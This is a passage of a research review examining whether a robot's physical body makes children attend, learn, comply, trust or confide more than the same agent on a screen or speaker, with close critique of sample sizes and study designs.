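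Some of the real robot's appeal wore off within minutes. During the five-minute learning phase, children looked at it for 6.6 seconds per minute in the first third and 4.3 seconds in the second third. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the children lost interest once they noticed how little the robot responded to them. An early lead in attention may therefore be a poor guide to how children respond to a robot they have owned for a month.

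### Liking

The children in Boston seem to have liked the robot and the tablet bear about equally. According to Boston Children's Hospital's *'Huggable,' a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress*, 93% of those who met the robot called it fun, and 92% wanted to play with it again. Responses to the tablet bear were similar, while the figures for the plush bear were 75% and 63%. The children made the most joyful remarks with the robot, but wrist sensors worn by some of them showed no significant difference in signs of stress.

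The robot's figures are probably too high. The researchers excluded five of the 18 children assigned to the robot because of technical faults, trouble with the wrist sensor or fear of the robot. A frightened child is unlikely to call the robot fun, so excluding that child raises its score.

A robot's body may increase children's sympathy more than their enjoyment. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of how robots adapt to their users, cites an experiment by Kwak and colleagues in which children showed significantly more empathy for a physical robot than for its on-screen counterpart. It also cites studies that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, or between a robot and a smart speaker. The review still concludes that a body "actively amplifies" an agent's social effects. That seems too sweeping, since the studies it cites suggest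 that a body can make people feel more for a machine without making them trust it more. Sympathy could help a robot persuade a child, for example if the robot pleaded not to be switched off, but that would need a separate experiment.

### Learning

Learning overlaps with persuasion because a child who learns a new word from a machine has accepted the meaning it gave. But a child can also learn more because she paid attention or practised for longer. So learning results can show whether a robot teaches better without showing whether children find it more convincing.

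In the alien experiment, children had to discover that aliens with yellow legs belonged on the purple planet and all the others on the orange one. They took a 12-item test before and after working with the robot. Children looked more at the real Nao than at the animated one but did not learn more from it. Their scores improved by an average of 1.7 items with the real robot and 2.4 with the animated one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

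The test was poorly suited to detecting small differences, because children tended either to work out the rule and do very well or to miss it altogether and keep putting purplish aliens on the purple planet. They also sorted the aliens on a large touchscreen that showed a tick or a cross after every move, so both groups could learn much of what they needed without paying attention to either robot.

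A far larger experiment also found no advantage. In *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots*, Vogt, van den Berghe and colleagues (2019) gave 194 young children seven lessons in English as a foreign language. They had preregistered their hypotheses and methods, so they couldn't quietly change them to suit the results. Children learned and remembered about as many words from a robot with a tablet as from the tablet alone. It didn't help when the robot used its body to act out a word's meaning.

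This is good evidence that adding a robot to a tablet lesson brings little, but weaker evidence about the effect of a physical body in general, because the children with the robot were using a tablet too. Konijn, Jansen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Social Robots for (Second) Language Learning in (Migrant) Primary School Children* that the tablet in such studies draws attention away from the robot and disrupts conversation, so they tested a Nao robot without one. In Dutch primary schools, 63 children aged four to six heard one interactive story a week for three weeks, 43 from the robot and 20 from an iPad that used the robot's voice. The children with the robot learned more over time, were more engaged and enjoyed the stories more.

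Konijn and colleagues gave children a long introduction to the robot before the lessons to limit the effect of novelty. The tablet group had no such introduction, so the robot group got extra time with their partner. The robot asked children to point at pictures on a sheet, while the tablet asked them to tap the screen. An experimenter in the room helped the robot interpret what children said. One version of the robot also greeted children and used their names. The tablet asked for a child's name but never introduced itself, so children had little reason to treat it as a character. An animated Nao on the iPad would have shown whether the robot's body made the difference or whether any character would have had the same effect.

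Removing the tablet doesn't always give the robot an advantage. Zhexenova and colleagues (2020), as described by De Winter and colleagues (2025), compared a robot alone, a tablet alone and a human teacher for learning letters, and found no significant differences in how much children learned.

Results from other tasks are mixed. Kennedy and colleagues cite a drumming game in which children performed better with a real robot than with a virtual one, and an experiment in which people remembered less of a conversation with a real robot, perhaps because its novelty distracted them. *Responsible Personalisation* cites a study by Leyzberg and colleagues in which a robot tutor in the room produced greater learning gains than a virtual tutor or a voice alone. A body may help most when the learner has to interact directly with the robot and has no other source of feedback, as in Konijn's lessons.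 Vogt's result suggests that the benefit is small or absent when much of the teaching already happens on a screen.

### Taking suggestions

Of these comparisons, the alien experiment comes closest to testing persuasion, though only as a by-product. Whenever a child went six seconds without sorting an alien, the robot suggested one. Children immediately followed the real robot's suggestions 89.5% of the time and the animated robot's 77.7% of the time.

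Kennedy and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.129), but it isn't small, at about 0.6 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 4 percentage points in the screen's favour to about 27 in the robot's. We can't tell from this experiment whether the robot's body has no effect or makes children considerably more compliant. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations would have required about 45 children in each group.

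Even a clear result would have been about a very easy request. Konijn and colleagues cite a study in which people followed a robot's instructions more closely than similar instructions from a tablet with the same voice. That supports the embodiment hypothesis more directly, but the robot had a face and the tablet only spoke, so the study did not compare the same agent in two bodies.

This evidence doesn't settle whether a robot in the room is better than the same agent on a screen at changing what a child believes, or at getting her to do something she would rather not do. The experiments with the talking doll and the three robots don't help, because neither had a screen version.

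### How many children a good test needs

Stower and colleagues narrowed 414 papers to 20 studies of children and robots and pooled the results. Their estimate for social trust was d = 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.38. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect.

Stower and colleagues combined very different experiments by sorting the conditions in each into "more human-like" and "more robot-like", so this figure does not estimate what a body adds. A robot that showed emotion might count as more human-like than one that didn't, and a human interviewer as more human-like than a robot. None of the studies of social trust compared different bodies, or a body with a screen. Five compared a robot with a human.

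For competency trust, two studies did vary the robot's embodiment. One appears to be the alien experiment, which Stower and colleagues classified by whether children followed the robot's instructions. The pooled estimate was −0.11, but its interval ran from −1.50 to 1.28, so the true effect could be large in either direction. Across all the competency-trust studies, the estimated effect of human-like features was small, positive and not significant when the researchers analysed competency trust alone. It became negative and significant when they analysed it together with social trust. Because the estimate changes sign with the statistical model, it is a poor basis for deciding how human-like a children's robot should be.

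The 0.18 is still a useful guess at how small the effects in this field may be, and the figure of 491 children per group follows from it. Suppose two groups of n children meet different versions of an agent, and we measure their trust in standard deviations. Even if children trust both versions equally, the group averages will differ a little by chance. The typical size of that difference, its standard error, is √(2/n).

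Researchers usually call a result significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because luck alone produces a difference that large only 5% of the time. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all experiments would fall short of the line. For 80% of them to cross it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. That gives d = 2.80 × √(2/n), which rearranges to:

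n = 2 × (2.80 / d)²

With the unrounded estimate of d = 0.179 and a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the sample, each group would need 491 children, or 982 altogether. Stower and colleagues calculate that 247 children would be enough if every child met both versions, because each child would serve as their own comparison. But the children would then know that there were two versions, and whichever they met first might affect how they judged the other.

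The same reasoning explains the 11% power of the existing studies. With 34 children in each group, the standard error is about 0.24, so an effect of 0.18 is only three-quarters of a standard error. The result would be significant only if chance pushed the estimate past 1.96 standard errors. If the 34 children were the total for both groups, the power would be about 8%. Because the formula squares the effect size, detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many children as detecting one of 0.18, or nearly 2,000 per group.

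The same formula gives the size of effect that the robot-against-screen experiments could reliably detect. The alien experiment, with groups of 15 and 13 children, had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.1. For a simple comparison of Konijn's 43 robot children with the 20 tablet children, the figure is about 0.8. Both are several times Stower's estimate, and even a slight increase in a child's trust could matter when a toy talks to her every day.

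### When children followed the screen more

Children sometimes respond more strongly to a screen, though researchers have mostly asked whether a robot influences them more than a screen or equally. Fong, Imuta and colleagues (2021), in *The digital social partner*, showed children aged four to six two tools for getting a sticker. The children heard that "nobody" used the more efficient tool and "everybody" used the less efficient one. Some children watched the demonstration live, others watched a video of it on a laptop, and others watched the video projected onto a small whiteboard.

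Children who had watched the laptop were more likely to choose the tool that everybody used, while those who had seen the live demonstration or the projection tended to choose the efficient one. Fong and colleagues suggest that children's experience with screen devices has taught them to treat what appears there as social information. That could explain why the projector had a different effect from the laptop, since few young children have a projector at home. This difference also rules out video alone as the explanation.

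No robot, chatbot or animated character took part in this experiment, so it can't show that an AI on a laptop would persuade children more than a robot in the room. But it is evidence against the assumption that a live demonstration always has more social influence than a recorded one. The people described as "everybody" were also absent in all three versions. In Haun and colleagues' study of two-year-olds, by contrast, children switched to their peers' method more often when the peers were still there. Physical presence may matter most when the pressure comes from someone who is watching, and much less when a child only hears what other people do, which a chatbot can easily tell them.

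Experiments that show children a physical robot on video are also evidence about screens. Two examples are Flanagan and colleagues' word-guessing game and Schleihauf and colleagues' experiment on pointless actions. Neither included a live robot for comparison, so they can't show whether the robot's physical presence would have increased its influence on the children.

*The early ontogeny of infants’ imitation of on screen humans and robots* (Sommer, Redshaw and colleagues, 2021) tested how well 230 children aged one to three imitated robots on a screen, people on a screen and people in the room. The children imitated the robots less well than the people, by an amount that varied with age. The study had no live robot, and toddlers might have copied one more than they copied the video. They did nearly as well after watching a person on video as after watching one live, and the small deficit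 soon disappeared, so the old advantage of being in the room seems to have shrunk for human demonstrators.

### What comparisons with adults add

There are more studies of adults, and the recent ones show less advantage for a physical robot than Li's survey did. Esterwood and colleagues pooled experiments that compared robots in the room with the same or similar robots on screens or in virtual reality. The participants' average age was about 30. Across 34 studies, they found no significant difference in how human-like people considered the robot, how socially present it felt or how engaged they were, but they didn't analyse persuasion.

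Esterwood and colleagues conclude that on-screen robots are a workable substitute for physical ones in research. But results varied widely between studies, so a body may matter only in some tasks. Most of the measures were questionnaires, and the researchers mention an earlier meta-analysis in which physical robots did better than on-screen ones on directly observed outcomes but not on people's own ratings. If that pattern is real, a person may rate a robot and its on-screen version about the same and still do more of what the physical robot suggests. That is a good reason to judge persuasion by what children do rather than by what they say about the robot.

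In their own experiment, Mara and colleagues had 119 people aged 17 to 75 watch a child-sized robot called Roboy talk with an actor about what it could do as a personal assistant. Each participant saw the same four-minute scene either live, in virtual reality, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary screen. The format affected how immediate the encounter felt, but the study found no clear effect on how likeable or eerie people found the robot, or on whether they wanted to buy one. With about 30 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences, and the participants only watched the robot and didn't speak to it.

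Clearer signals from a body don't guarantee better results either. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) reports one experiment with a simple virtual agent and a follow-up with a robot. The researchers believe the robot's gaze was easier to read because its head physically moved. But if embodiment had any effect on how quickly people finished the task, it more likely favoured the virtual agent. Other differences between the two experiments may have played a part.

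Touch may explain some of the disagreement. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) cites research in which having a body made a robot feel more socially present when people could touch it, but had no effect or a negative one when they couldn't. This fits van Straten and colleagues' conclusion that physical interaction brings children closer to a robot. If the same is true of persuasion, a Nao that children aren't allowed to touch could influence them less than a cheap AI toy they take to bed. But touch alone isn't enough. In the Boston trial, children touched the plush bear more than the robot or the tablet, and it engaged them least.

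People also take advice from machines that have no body. In *Trust Me on This One* (Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers, 2021), people answered a general knowledge quiz with help from a virtual assistant that tried to sway their final answers through text, a robotic voice or a human-sounding voice. Only the way the assistant communicated varied, and people changed their answers to match its advice significantly more often when it used the human-sounding voice than when it used text. They may have conformed because they were unsure of the answers (informational conformity), and the experiment didn't include a robot, so it can't show how much a body would have added. If children respond in the same way, a talking bear may owe part of its influence to its voice, which a phone can also use.

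## Do children confide more in robots than in screens or speakers?

Evidence about persuasion can't answer this question, because a child who ignores all of a toy's suggestions may still tell it her secrets. Researchers also use "disclosure" for at least three things: giving up a secret under repeated questioning, reporting distress to an interviewer, and giving a device personal data such as a phone number.

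Children may freely share one kind of personal information and withhold another. *Agents presenting themselves as Strangers during Privacy Permission Requests* (Zwart, 2021) describes children who volunteered to a machine that they had trouble with bullies at school or felt insecure about a medical diagnosis. Most children in the same experiment did not give the machine a phone number. A study that counted only phone numbers would miss the more private disclosures.

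### Giving up a secret

In an experiment by Bethel, Stevenson and Scassellati (2011), children aged four to six played follow-the-leader with an adult and with a humanoid robot. The lead investigator had told each child a secret and asked them to keep it. During a break in the game, the children faced five questions meant to draw the secret out. They were as likely to tell the robot as the adult, and needed a similar amount of prompting.

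The experiment compares a robot with a person, so it can't show whether the robot's body helped. The secret also belonged to the investigator, and the children lost nothing by telling it. Like the forbidden-box test, the experiment measures how well children follow an instruction under pressure, and children who told the investigator's secret may still be unwilling to tell their own.

Leite and Lehman, in *The Robot Who Knew Too Much*, studied the reverse, where a robot reveals something a child has kept from it. Each of 28 children aged four to ten picked two of five cardboard superheroes and shut them in a treasure chest for a future storyteller. The experimenter turned her back to make the choice feel private, but a hidden antenna read tags on the characters and sent the choice to a robot called Jimmy. The child then carried the chest to Jimmy, and the two chatted. Jimmy told half of the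 children a story about the two characters in the closed chest, and the other half a story about characters they had just mentioned.

Most children who heard Jimmy name their hidden characters looked at the chest to make sure it was shut. Adults accompanying the children, who didn't know the experiment's purpose, rated each child's reaction from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Among children aged seven to ten, the average was 3.3 when Jimmy revealed the secret and 4.6 when it didn't. Among younger children, the averages were nearly the same, at 3.8 and 3.9. Girls, but not boys, also reacted more negatively when Jimmy revealed the secret. But the adults rated only one older boy and one younger girl who heard their secret revealed, so it's unclear whether age or sex explains the differences.

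Children whose secret came out rated Jimmy a worse storyteller, but there was no significant difference in how much they liked it or whether they wanted to play with it again. With 14 children in each group, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference, and average liking was slightly lower after the revelation (4.3 against 4.7 out of 5). The secret was also trivial, because Leite and Lehman deliberately avoided personal information. If children react in the same way when the secret matters, a child may stay fond of a toy that has already revealed hers, and her parents could learn little from her fondness about whether the toy is safe to talk to. The hidden antenna also shows that a machine with sensors can collect information that a child never chose to share.

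### Telling a robot about distress

In *Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?* (2022), Nida Itrat Abbasi and colleagues at the University of Cambridge used a Nao robot to interview 28 children aged eight to 13 in 45-minute sessions. The robot asked the children about happy and sad memories, showed them a picture to interpret and read out two standard questionnaires, one about mood and one about anxiety and depression. The children had already answered questions about their wellbeing online.

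Sarah Collins (2022) reports in a university news article that children with few signs of trouble gave the robot more positive answers, while those with more signs gave it more negative ones. The researchers suggest that the robot may have helped the troubled children reveal their true feelings.

The way the researchers sorted the children could produce this pattern even if the robot had no effect. They grouped the children by their answers to the mood questionnaire, which the robot had read out. Suppose all the children answer honestly both times, but their moods vary from week to week. Children who feel unusually low on the day they meet the robot will tend to be in the high-concern group, and their other answers that day will look worse than the ones they gave online. The opposite will happen with children who feel unusually cheerful that day, who will tend to be in the low-concern group.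 Sorting the children by their earlier online answers would not have favoured the robot in this way.

A follow-up study has the same problem. Abbasi, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions*, had 40 children from several countries meet the robot by video call three times, at least a week apart. In the high-concern group, the median score for anxiety and low mood was 9 out of 75 on the online form and 26 when the robot asked the questions. The parents' answers about these children had a median of 8.5. But across all 40 children, the children reported only slightly more distress to the robot than on the form, with average scores of 12.6 and 11.2.

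In the second and third sessions, the high-concern group's median fell to 18.5, as we would expect if some of these children had been having a bad day at the first session. But 18.5 is still about twice the figure from the online form, so changing moods may not be the whole explanation.

The order of the tests could also matter, because the children always filled in the form before meeting the robot and so had already had time to think about the questions. In the follow-up, the researchers emailed the form to the parents, and a child may well have answered it with a parent looking on. Some of the extra distress that children reported to the robot may therefore be distress they had hidden from their parents. The researchers could have dealt with both problems by having half of the children meet the robot first and making sure that every child filled in the form alone.

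Adults were also nearby when children talked to the robot. In the 2022 study, a parent and members of the research team watched from the next room. In the follow-up, a researcher controlled the robot and parents stayed within earshot. An audience seems more likely to make a child hold back than open up, so it can't easily explain why troubled children reported more distress to the robot, though it could explain why the other children gave more cheerful answers.

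Both studies compare a written form with a spoken interview by a robot. Neither had a human interviewer or a talking tablet ask the same questions, so the children may have confided more because of the robot's body, because they were speaking aloud, or because something responded to them.

The Cambridge team compared their first video session with their earlier laboratory sessions, in which 41 other children had done the same tasks with the robot in the room. The two groups did not differ significantly in the distress they reported. This is weak evidence about the effect of the robot's physical presence, because the researchers didn't assign children to the two settings at random. The laboratory group came from the Cambridge area, while only eight of the 40 children on video lived in the UK.

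If anything, being in the room with the robot made some children more nervous than seeing it on video. Among those with a middling level of concern, the median score for anxiety about the robot was 24 in the laboratory and 18 on video. Abbasi, Spitale and colleagues report in *Humanoid Robots for Wellbeing Assessment in Children* that 89.2% of the 37 children in the laboratory felt some anxiety towards the robot, but this figure includes any child who scored even one point above the minimum on an 11-item scale. When the robot asked about their day, seven of the 17 more anxious children waited for a second prompt before answering, compared with four of the 20 less anxious ones.

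Children can be nervous about a robot and still value it as a listener. In the video study, the children with the most concerns were more anxious about the robot than those with the fewest, but they also rated it more highly as a confidante.

### A robot against a smart speaker

Zwart's master's thesis contains the most direct test with children. At two primary schools in the Dutch city of Enschede, 79 children aged eight to 12 each talked for about five minutes with a machine called Rob. For each child, Rob was either a Furhat, a robot bust with a moving human face projected onto it, or a Google Home Mini, a small round smart speaker. Both ran without a hidden operator and followed the same script.

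Rob first told the child about itself, which may encourage children to confide. It then asked for the child's name, a phone number, the brand of computer at home and the names of the two people closest to the child, giving a reason for each request. Zwart scored each response from 1 for a firm no to 4 for a firm yes. Among the 60 children in the final analysis, the average score was 2.36 with the robot and 2.38 with the speaker.

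This near-tie is less informative than it looks. In about half of the conversations, Rob's voice changed during the requests, as did the Furhat's face, to suggest that a stranger was asking. Zwart excluded children who didn't recognise the stranger, which left 15 who had met the stranger through the robot but only six through the speaker. Among children whose Rob stayed the same, which is the fairer comparison, the average was 2.50 for the 19 with the robot and 2.40 for the 20 with the speaker.

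With groups of this size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. From the reported averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 points in the speaker's favour to about 0.6 points in the robot's. So a very large advantage for the robot is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

The score is also a rough measure of willingness to confide. Almost every child gave a name, and several who gave no phone number simply didn't know one. Both machines were in the room during every conversation, and a few children talking to the speaker kept looking at the Furhat, so the robot may have affected the speaker group as well.

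The children told both the robot and the speaker more than we might expect from what children say about their privacy. In a small pilot survey, Zwart asked other children how willingly they would give such details to a website or an app. Their answers for the same four details averaged about 1.6 on the same scale, compared with about 2.4 for the robot and speaker. The survey was hypothetical, and the children filled it in at home, but this gap is far larger than the one between robot and speaker. Children may find it harder to refuse a friendly voice that is waiting for an answer.

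A body may also affect who children think receives their information. Rob had told the children that a company called Robot B.V. had programmed it. Afterwards, 55% of those with the unchanging speaker believed that they had given information only to Rob, compared with 26% of those with the unchanging robot. Children who had met the robot more often thought that the company had the information too. One 11-year-old who had talked to the Furhat expected it to "send everything to the company afterwards". Zwart suggests that children can more easily imagine a company behind a high-tech machine. With about 20 children in each group, the difference may be due to chance, but it runs against the idea that a more human-looking machine makes children less aware of its maker.

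### A robot against a screen and a headset

*Sharing stressors with a social robot prototype* (Björling, Ling and colleagues, 2021) compared the same robot in three forms, which makes it a better test of embodiment. But its 66 participants were aged 14 to 19, with an average age of 17, so the results may not hold for younger children.

The physical robot was two stacked boxes covered in felt, with a tablet for a face. The researchers built a digital copy and showed it both on a monitor and in a virtual-reality headset. Each participant met all three versions in varying order and told each one about a different stressful event. The robot asked participants whether they would like to share a story, whether they wanted to say more, and how the event had made them feel. Nobody refused in any of the 198 conversations.

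The physical robot didn't draw out more talk than the other two versions. Participants said an average of 104 words to it, 119 to the robot on a monitor and 108 to the one in virtual reality. An overall test suggested some difference between the versions, but no two differed significantly. Boys said far more than girls (about 142 words against 96), a wider gap than between any two versions.

Word counts don't measure how private the talk was. Most participants described schoolwork and exams, and a long complaint about homework may reveal less than one sentence about a fight at home. The same caution applies to the hospital trial in Boston, where children talked most with the robot bear.

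Björling and colleagues report that participants rated the physical robot the most comfortable and felt significantly closer to it than to the robot on the monitor (3.83 against 3.48). They trusted the two almost equally (4.30 and 4.29). This fits the earlier evidence that a body can make people feel more for a machine without making them trust it more.

When the researchers asked which version participants would prefer for sharing stress in future, 47.7% chose virtual reality, 30.8% the physical robot and 21.5% the monitor. Those who preferred the physical robot called it "huggable" and "fuzzy". Many who chose virtual reality said it felt more private. One 17-year-old said that in the headset it no longer seemed as though someone might overhear at any second.

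The operators sat in view and listened to the conversation, and the researchers had told participants that a person was controlling the robot. The headset hid the operators but did not make the conversation any more private. A feeling of privacy may therefore matter more to teenagers than the robot's body does, and a phone under the bedclothes could provide it as well as a robot could. The visible operators may also have made everyone more guarded. Zwart cites research in which people disclosed less to a machine and felt more judged when a person was operating it.

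### When a body made a difference to adults

Most research on bodies and disclosure has tested adults, and some of it found that people disclosed more to an agent with a body. Zwart cites an experiment by Vitale and colleagues as one example. Their agent asked for personal information at suitable points in a conversation, much as Rob did, but people received the full privacy policy at the start. Zwart also mentions similar increases when people had physical contact with an agent or when the agent was especially sociable. A body that people can touch may therefore encourage disclosure in a way that a bust on a table does not.

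Laban, George and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, found a different pattern in three experiments. Each participant answered questions about everyday life from a Nao robot, a Google Nest Mini speaker and a human experimenter. All three asked scripted questions, and participants believed that the two machines worked by themselves. The researchers counted the average number of words in an answer:

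| Experiment | Participants | To the person | To the robot | To the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 132 | 97 | 90 |
| 2 | 27 | 89 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | 61 | 127 | 86 | 85 |

People said the most to the human, and the difference was significant in the second and third experiments. They said about the same amount to the robot and the speaker in each experiment. In the largest, the confidence interval for the difference ran from about 22 more words to the speaker to about 24 more to the robot. Laban and colleagues conclude that embodiment influences how much people disclose, but the difference in word count was between the human and the machines.

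In all three experiments, people felt they had disclosed more to the robot than to the speaker, although the difference was significant only in the second (3.87 against 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also spoke to the robot in a higher-pitched voice. So a body may change how a conversation feels without changing how much people say. This is a reason for caution about studies that ask children how much they told a robot, because a child might remember the exchange as more intimate than it was.

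### Bodies and machines

Children confide in machines, sometimes as readily as in an adult, but no experiment described here shows that a machine's body makes them confide more. The closest tests found small differences that chance could explain, with slightly more disclosure to the robot in Zwart's fairer comparison and slightly more talk to the monitor in Björling's. A large effect seems unlikely, at least when children or teenagers first meet a machine at school, but both studies could easily have missed a small one.

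Neither study resembles how a child might use an AI toy at home. Zwart's conversations lasted about five minutes, and Björling's participants took about 20 minutes to finish all three conversations and the surveys. A child who takes a talking bear to bed every night can touch it, get used to it and talk to it with no adult in the room. Any of these might make her confide more, but she can also get used to a chatbot on a phone and talk to it alone. To find out what the bear's body adds, researchers would have to give some children the bear and others the same voice on a phone, and follow both groups for several weeks.

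## What besides a body makes children trust or follow a machine?

If a body makes at most a modest difference to what children tell a machine, something else must explain why they confide in it. Van Straten and colleagues reviewed 86 studies and found that how close children felt to a robot was fairly consistently linked to how well it responded to them and what role it had. The evidence on trust was thinner. A few studies suggested that children trusted a responsive robot more. Children did not trust a robot more when it showed emotion or remembered earlier meetings, and there were too few results on most other features to draw a conclusion.

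The review doesn't estimate how strong any of these effects are, because the studies differed too much to pool, and half of them had 27 children or fewer. It also left out studies of purely on-screen characters, so it doesn't show whether the same features work without a body. Responsiveness and role may stand out partly because they are easy to vary. An experimenter can give a robot a role in one sentence, but robots of that period had trouble producing convincing facial expressions.

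### Novices and teachers

Children felt closest to a robot when it played a younger creature, less able than they were. That role could make children fond of a machine without giving it much authority. The toddler-like doll persuaded few children to open the forbidden box, while children in the alien-sorting experiment usually went along with the robot teacher. But the requests were very different, and neither experiment tested the same machine in both roles, so we don't know how much of the difference was due to the role.

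Van Straten and colleagues conclude that closeness depends mainly on features that children can easily notice and that don't require advanced technology. A company can therefore produce it with little effort, for example by adding a line to a chatbot's instructions that makes it act like a clumsy friend who needs the child's help.

### Asking questions and sharing secrets

Asking someone about themselves is a simple way to be responsive, and this feature has the best experiment behind it. In *On sharing and caring*, Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2022) tested 293 children aged seven to ten at a science museum in Amsterdam. Each child read a Nao robot eight questions from a sheet, such as "How old are you?", and a hidden operator chose when it answered. For half of the children, the robot followed four of its answers with a question about the child, such as what sport they liked to play.

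Separately, the researchers varied how personal Nao's answers were. Nao told some children only plain facts and told others about its weaknesses, for instance that the researchers would replace it with a newer robot if it began to malfunction. It also told the second group that it didn't usually talk about such things.

Children rated their trust in Nao at 4.09 out of 5 when it had asked them questions, against 3.85 when it hadn't, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The scale measured social trust, with items about whether Nao was honest and could keep a secret. Nao's personal revelations left trust unchanged (3.98 against 3.97). They slightly lowered children's belief that it understood their feelings, but with so many comparisons that result could easily be due to chance. Neither the questions nor the revelations made children feel closer to Nao.

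Nao responded to each answer with only a short, neutral remark, yet children whom it had questioned were more likely to think that it understood their thoughts. A follow-up analysis suggested that this belief explained the rise in trust. But the researchers measured both belief and trust after the conversation, so children who already trusted Nao may have rated its understanding more generously. The questions also made the conversation longer, which may itself have increased trust.

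Van Straten and colleagues suggest that Nao's revelations failed because they came too soon after the children met the robot. Some children also doubted that Nao was confiding only in them, since so many others were taking part. The researchers describe an experiment by Martelaro and colleagues in which high-school students felt closer to a robot, and trusted it more, when it gradually revealed worry, embarrassment and loneliness. Those students were older, but their robot also claimed to have feelings, whereas Nao disclosed real weaknesses. A robot that invents feelings may be more persuasive than one that honestly describes its limits.

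### Admitting to being a machine

Three experiments by the same Amsterdam group tested how children respond when they learn more about what a robot is. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) had 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine play with Nao for about 12 minutes, while an experimenter interrupted 14 times. After Nao told a fairytale, for example, she told some children that people had put the story into its computer beforehand, and talked to the others about dragons and witches. Nao behaved the same way with everyone. Children who heard that it lacked intelligence, feelings and self-awareness found it less human-like and trusted it less than the others did, but felt just as close to it.

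In *The wizard and I* (2022), researchers let some of the 168 children see that a person was operating the robot. These children thought the robot was less autonomous and less human-like than the others did, but they trusted it as much and felt as close to it.

In *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told some of 276 children aged eight to ten that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. These children both trusted it less and felt less close to it. The explanation may have had more effect because it came from the robot, but this was also the largest of the three experiments and so the most likely to detect a small drop in closeness.

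The researchers' analysis suggested that trust fell because children anthropomorphised the robot less. This is hard to reconcile with the remote-control experiment, in which anthropomorphism fell but trust didn't. Perhaps anthropomorphism fell too little in that experiment to affect trust, or perhaps children can accept that someone else is steering a robot more easily than they can trust one that has no feelings.

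Either way, a company that wants children to trust its product has a reason to keep quiet about what the product lacks. But van Straten's doctoral research found that children may see a robot as a potential friend regardless of what they know about its limitations (University of Amsterdam, 2021).

A robot that merely acts like a machine seems to affect children less than one that admits to being a machine. In *Child's Personality and Self-Disclosures to a Robot Persona "In-The-Wild"* (Neerincx, Li and colleagues, 2023), 73 children at a Dutch science festival talked about the COVID-19 pandemic with one of two Nao robots. One waved, scratched its head and said "hmm", while the other bleeped and moved its arms stiffly. Children said about as much to the bleeping robot (88 words on average) as to the human-like one (78). Their conversations with the bleeping robot lasted 46 seconds longer, but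 that may include time the robot spent talking or bleeping. The children also rated the two robots similarly, so the difference in behaviour may have been too small to test the idea properly.

### Looking pleased or disappointed

A machine can also influence a child without speaking. In a pilot study, *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues, 2025), 22 children at a Paris school made necklaces with QTrobot, a small humanoid with a screen for a face. In each of 12 rounds, the child chose a bead and showed it to the robot, which looked happy or sad. The child could then keep the bead or swap it for another. A hidden operator controlled the robot.

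Children swapped the bead 124 times out of 132 when the robot looked sad, but only 15 times out of 132 when it looked happy.

It's much less clear why. The children may have felt sorry for the robot or wanted to please it, or they may have taken a sad face to mean "wrong answer" in a guessing game. Zibetti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, and they didn't interview the children afterwards. They also had no condition in which the robot showed no emotion, or said in a neutral tone that it was sad. And a child gives up very little by changing a bead. It would be more worrying if a robot's sad face made a child stay when she wanted to go home, but the study didn't test that.

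The expression worked about equally well whether the robot used its face, its body or both. Children went along with it 81 times out of 88 when only the face moved, 81 when only the body moved, and 79 when both did. The face was a picture on a screen, so a tablet could show the same one. But the robot's body was in front of the child even when it didn't move.

### Sounding sure

The most striking persuasion results come from teenagers. In *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025), 40 Swedish high-school students, aged about 18 on average, judged eight statements about electric circuits with a Furhat robot. Each student first chose "true" or "false" alone, then heard the robot's answer and four arguments for it, and then made a final choice. The robot argued for the right answer on six statements and for the wrong one on the two easiest. It ran without a hidden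 operator and never told the students who had been right.

Students initially disagreed with the robot 139 times and switched to its answer in 117 of those cases (84%). When the robot was wrong, they gave up a correct answer 34 times out of 45. They switched somewhat more often when the robot was right (83 times out of 94), but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for question difficulty. Weaker students were no more likely to switch than stronger ones. This robot gave reasons, unlike a group of robots that only name a line, so it persuaded students in the full sense.

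On four of the questions, the researchers also varied how sure the robot seemed. The confident version said things like "I'm convinced", spoke faster and looked straight at the student. The hesitant one paused, tilted its head and said it might be wrong. Students who had disagreed with the robot switched to its answer 94.4% of the time when it was confident, 82.6% when it was neutral and 71.4% when it was hesitant.

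These percentages correspond to 17 cases out of 18, 19 out of 23 and 10 out of 14. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for ability and difficulty, found a clear difference between the confident and hesitant robots (p = 0.001). But a simple test of 17 out of 18 against 10 out of 14 gives a p-value of about 0.14, so the result depends heavily on the model. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

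Even when the robot said it might be wrong, it won over most of the students who had disagreed with it, perhaps because its arguments sounded good regardless of its tone. In a separate survey, people who watched clips of the hesitant robot rated it only slightly uncertain (2.9 on a scale from 1 to 7), so a stronger warning might have worked better.

Students who used language models more were also more likely to accept the robot's wrong answers. The researchers suggest that familiarity with AI makes people more susceptible to its errors. But they compared students on many characteristics, and making many comparisons often produces a p-value as low as this one (0.038) by chance.

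The experiment had no text-only condition. If students had read the same arguments on a screen, they might have changed their minds just as often.

### Mistakes and familiarity

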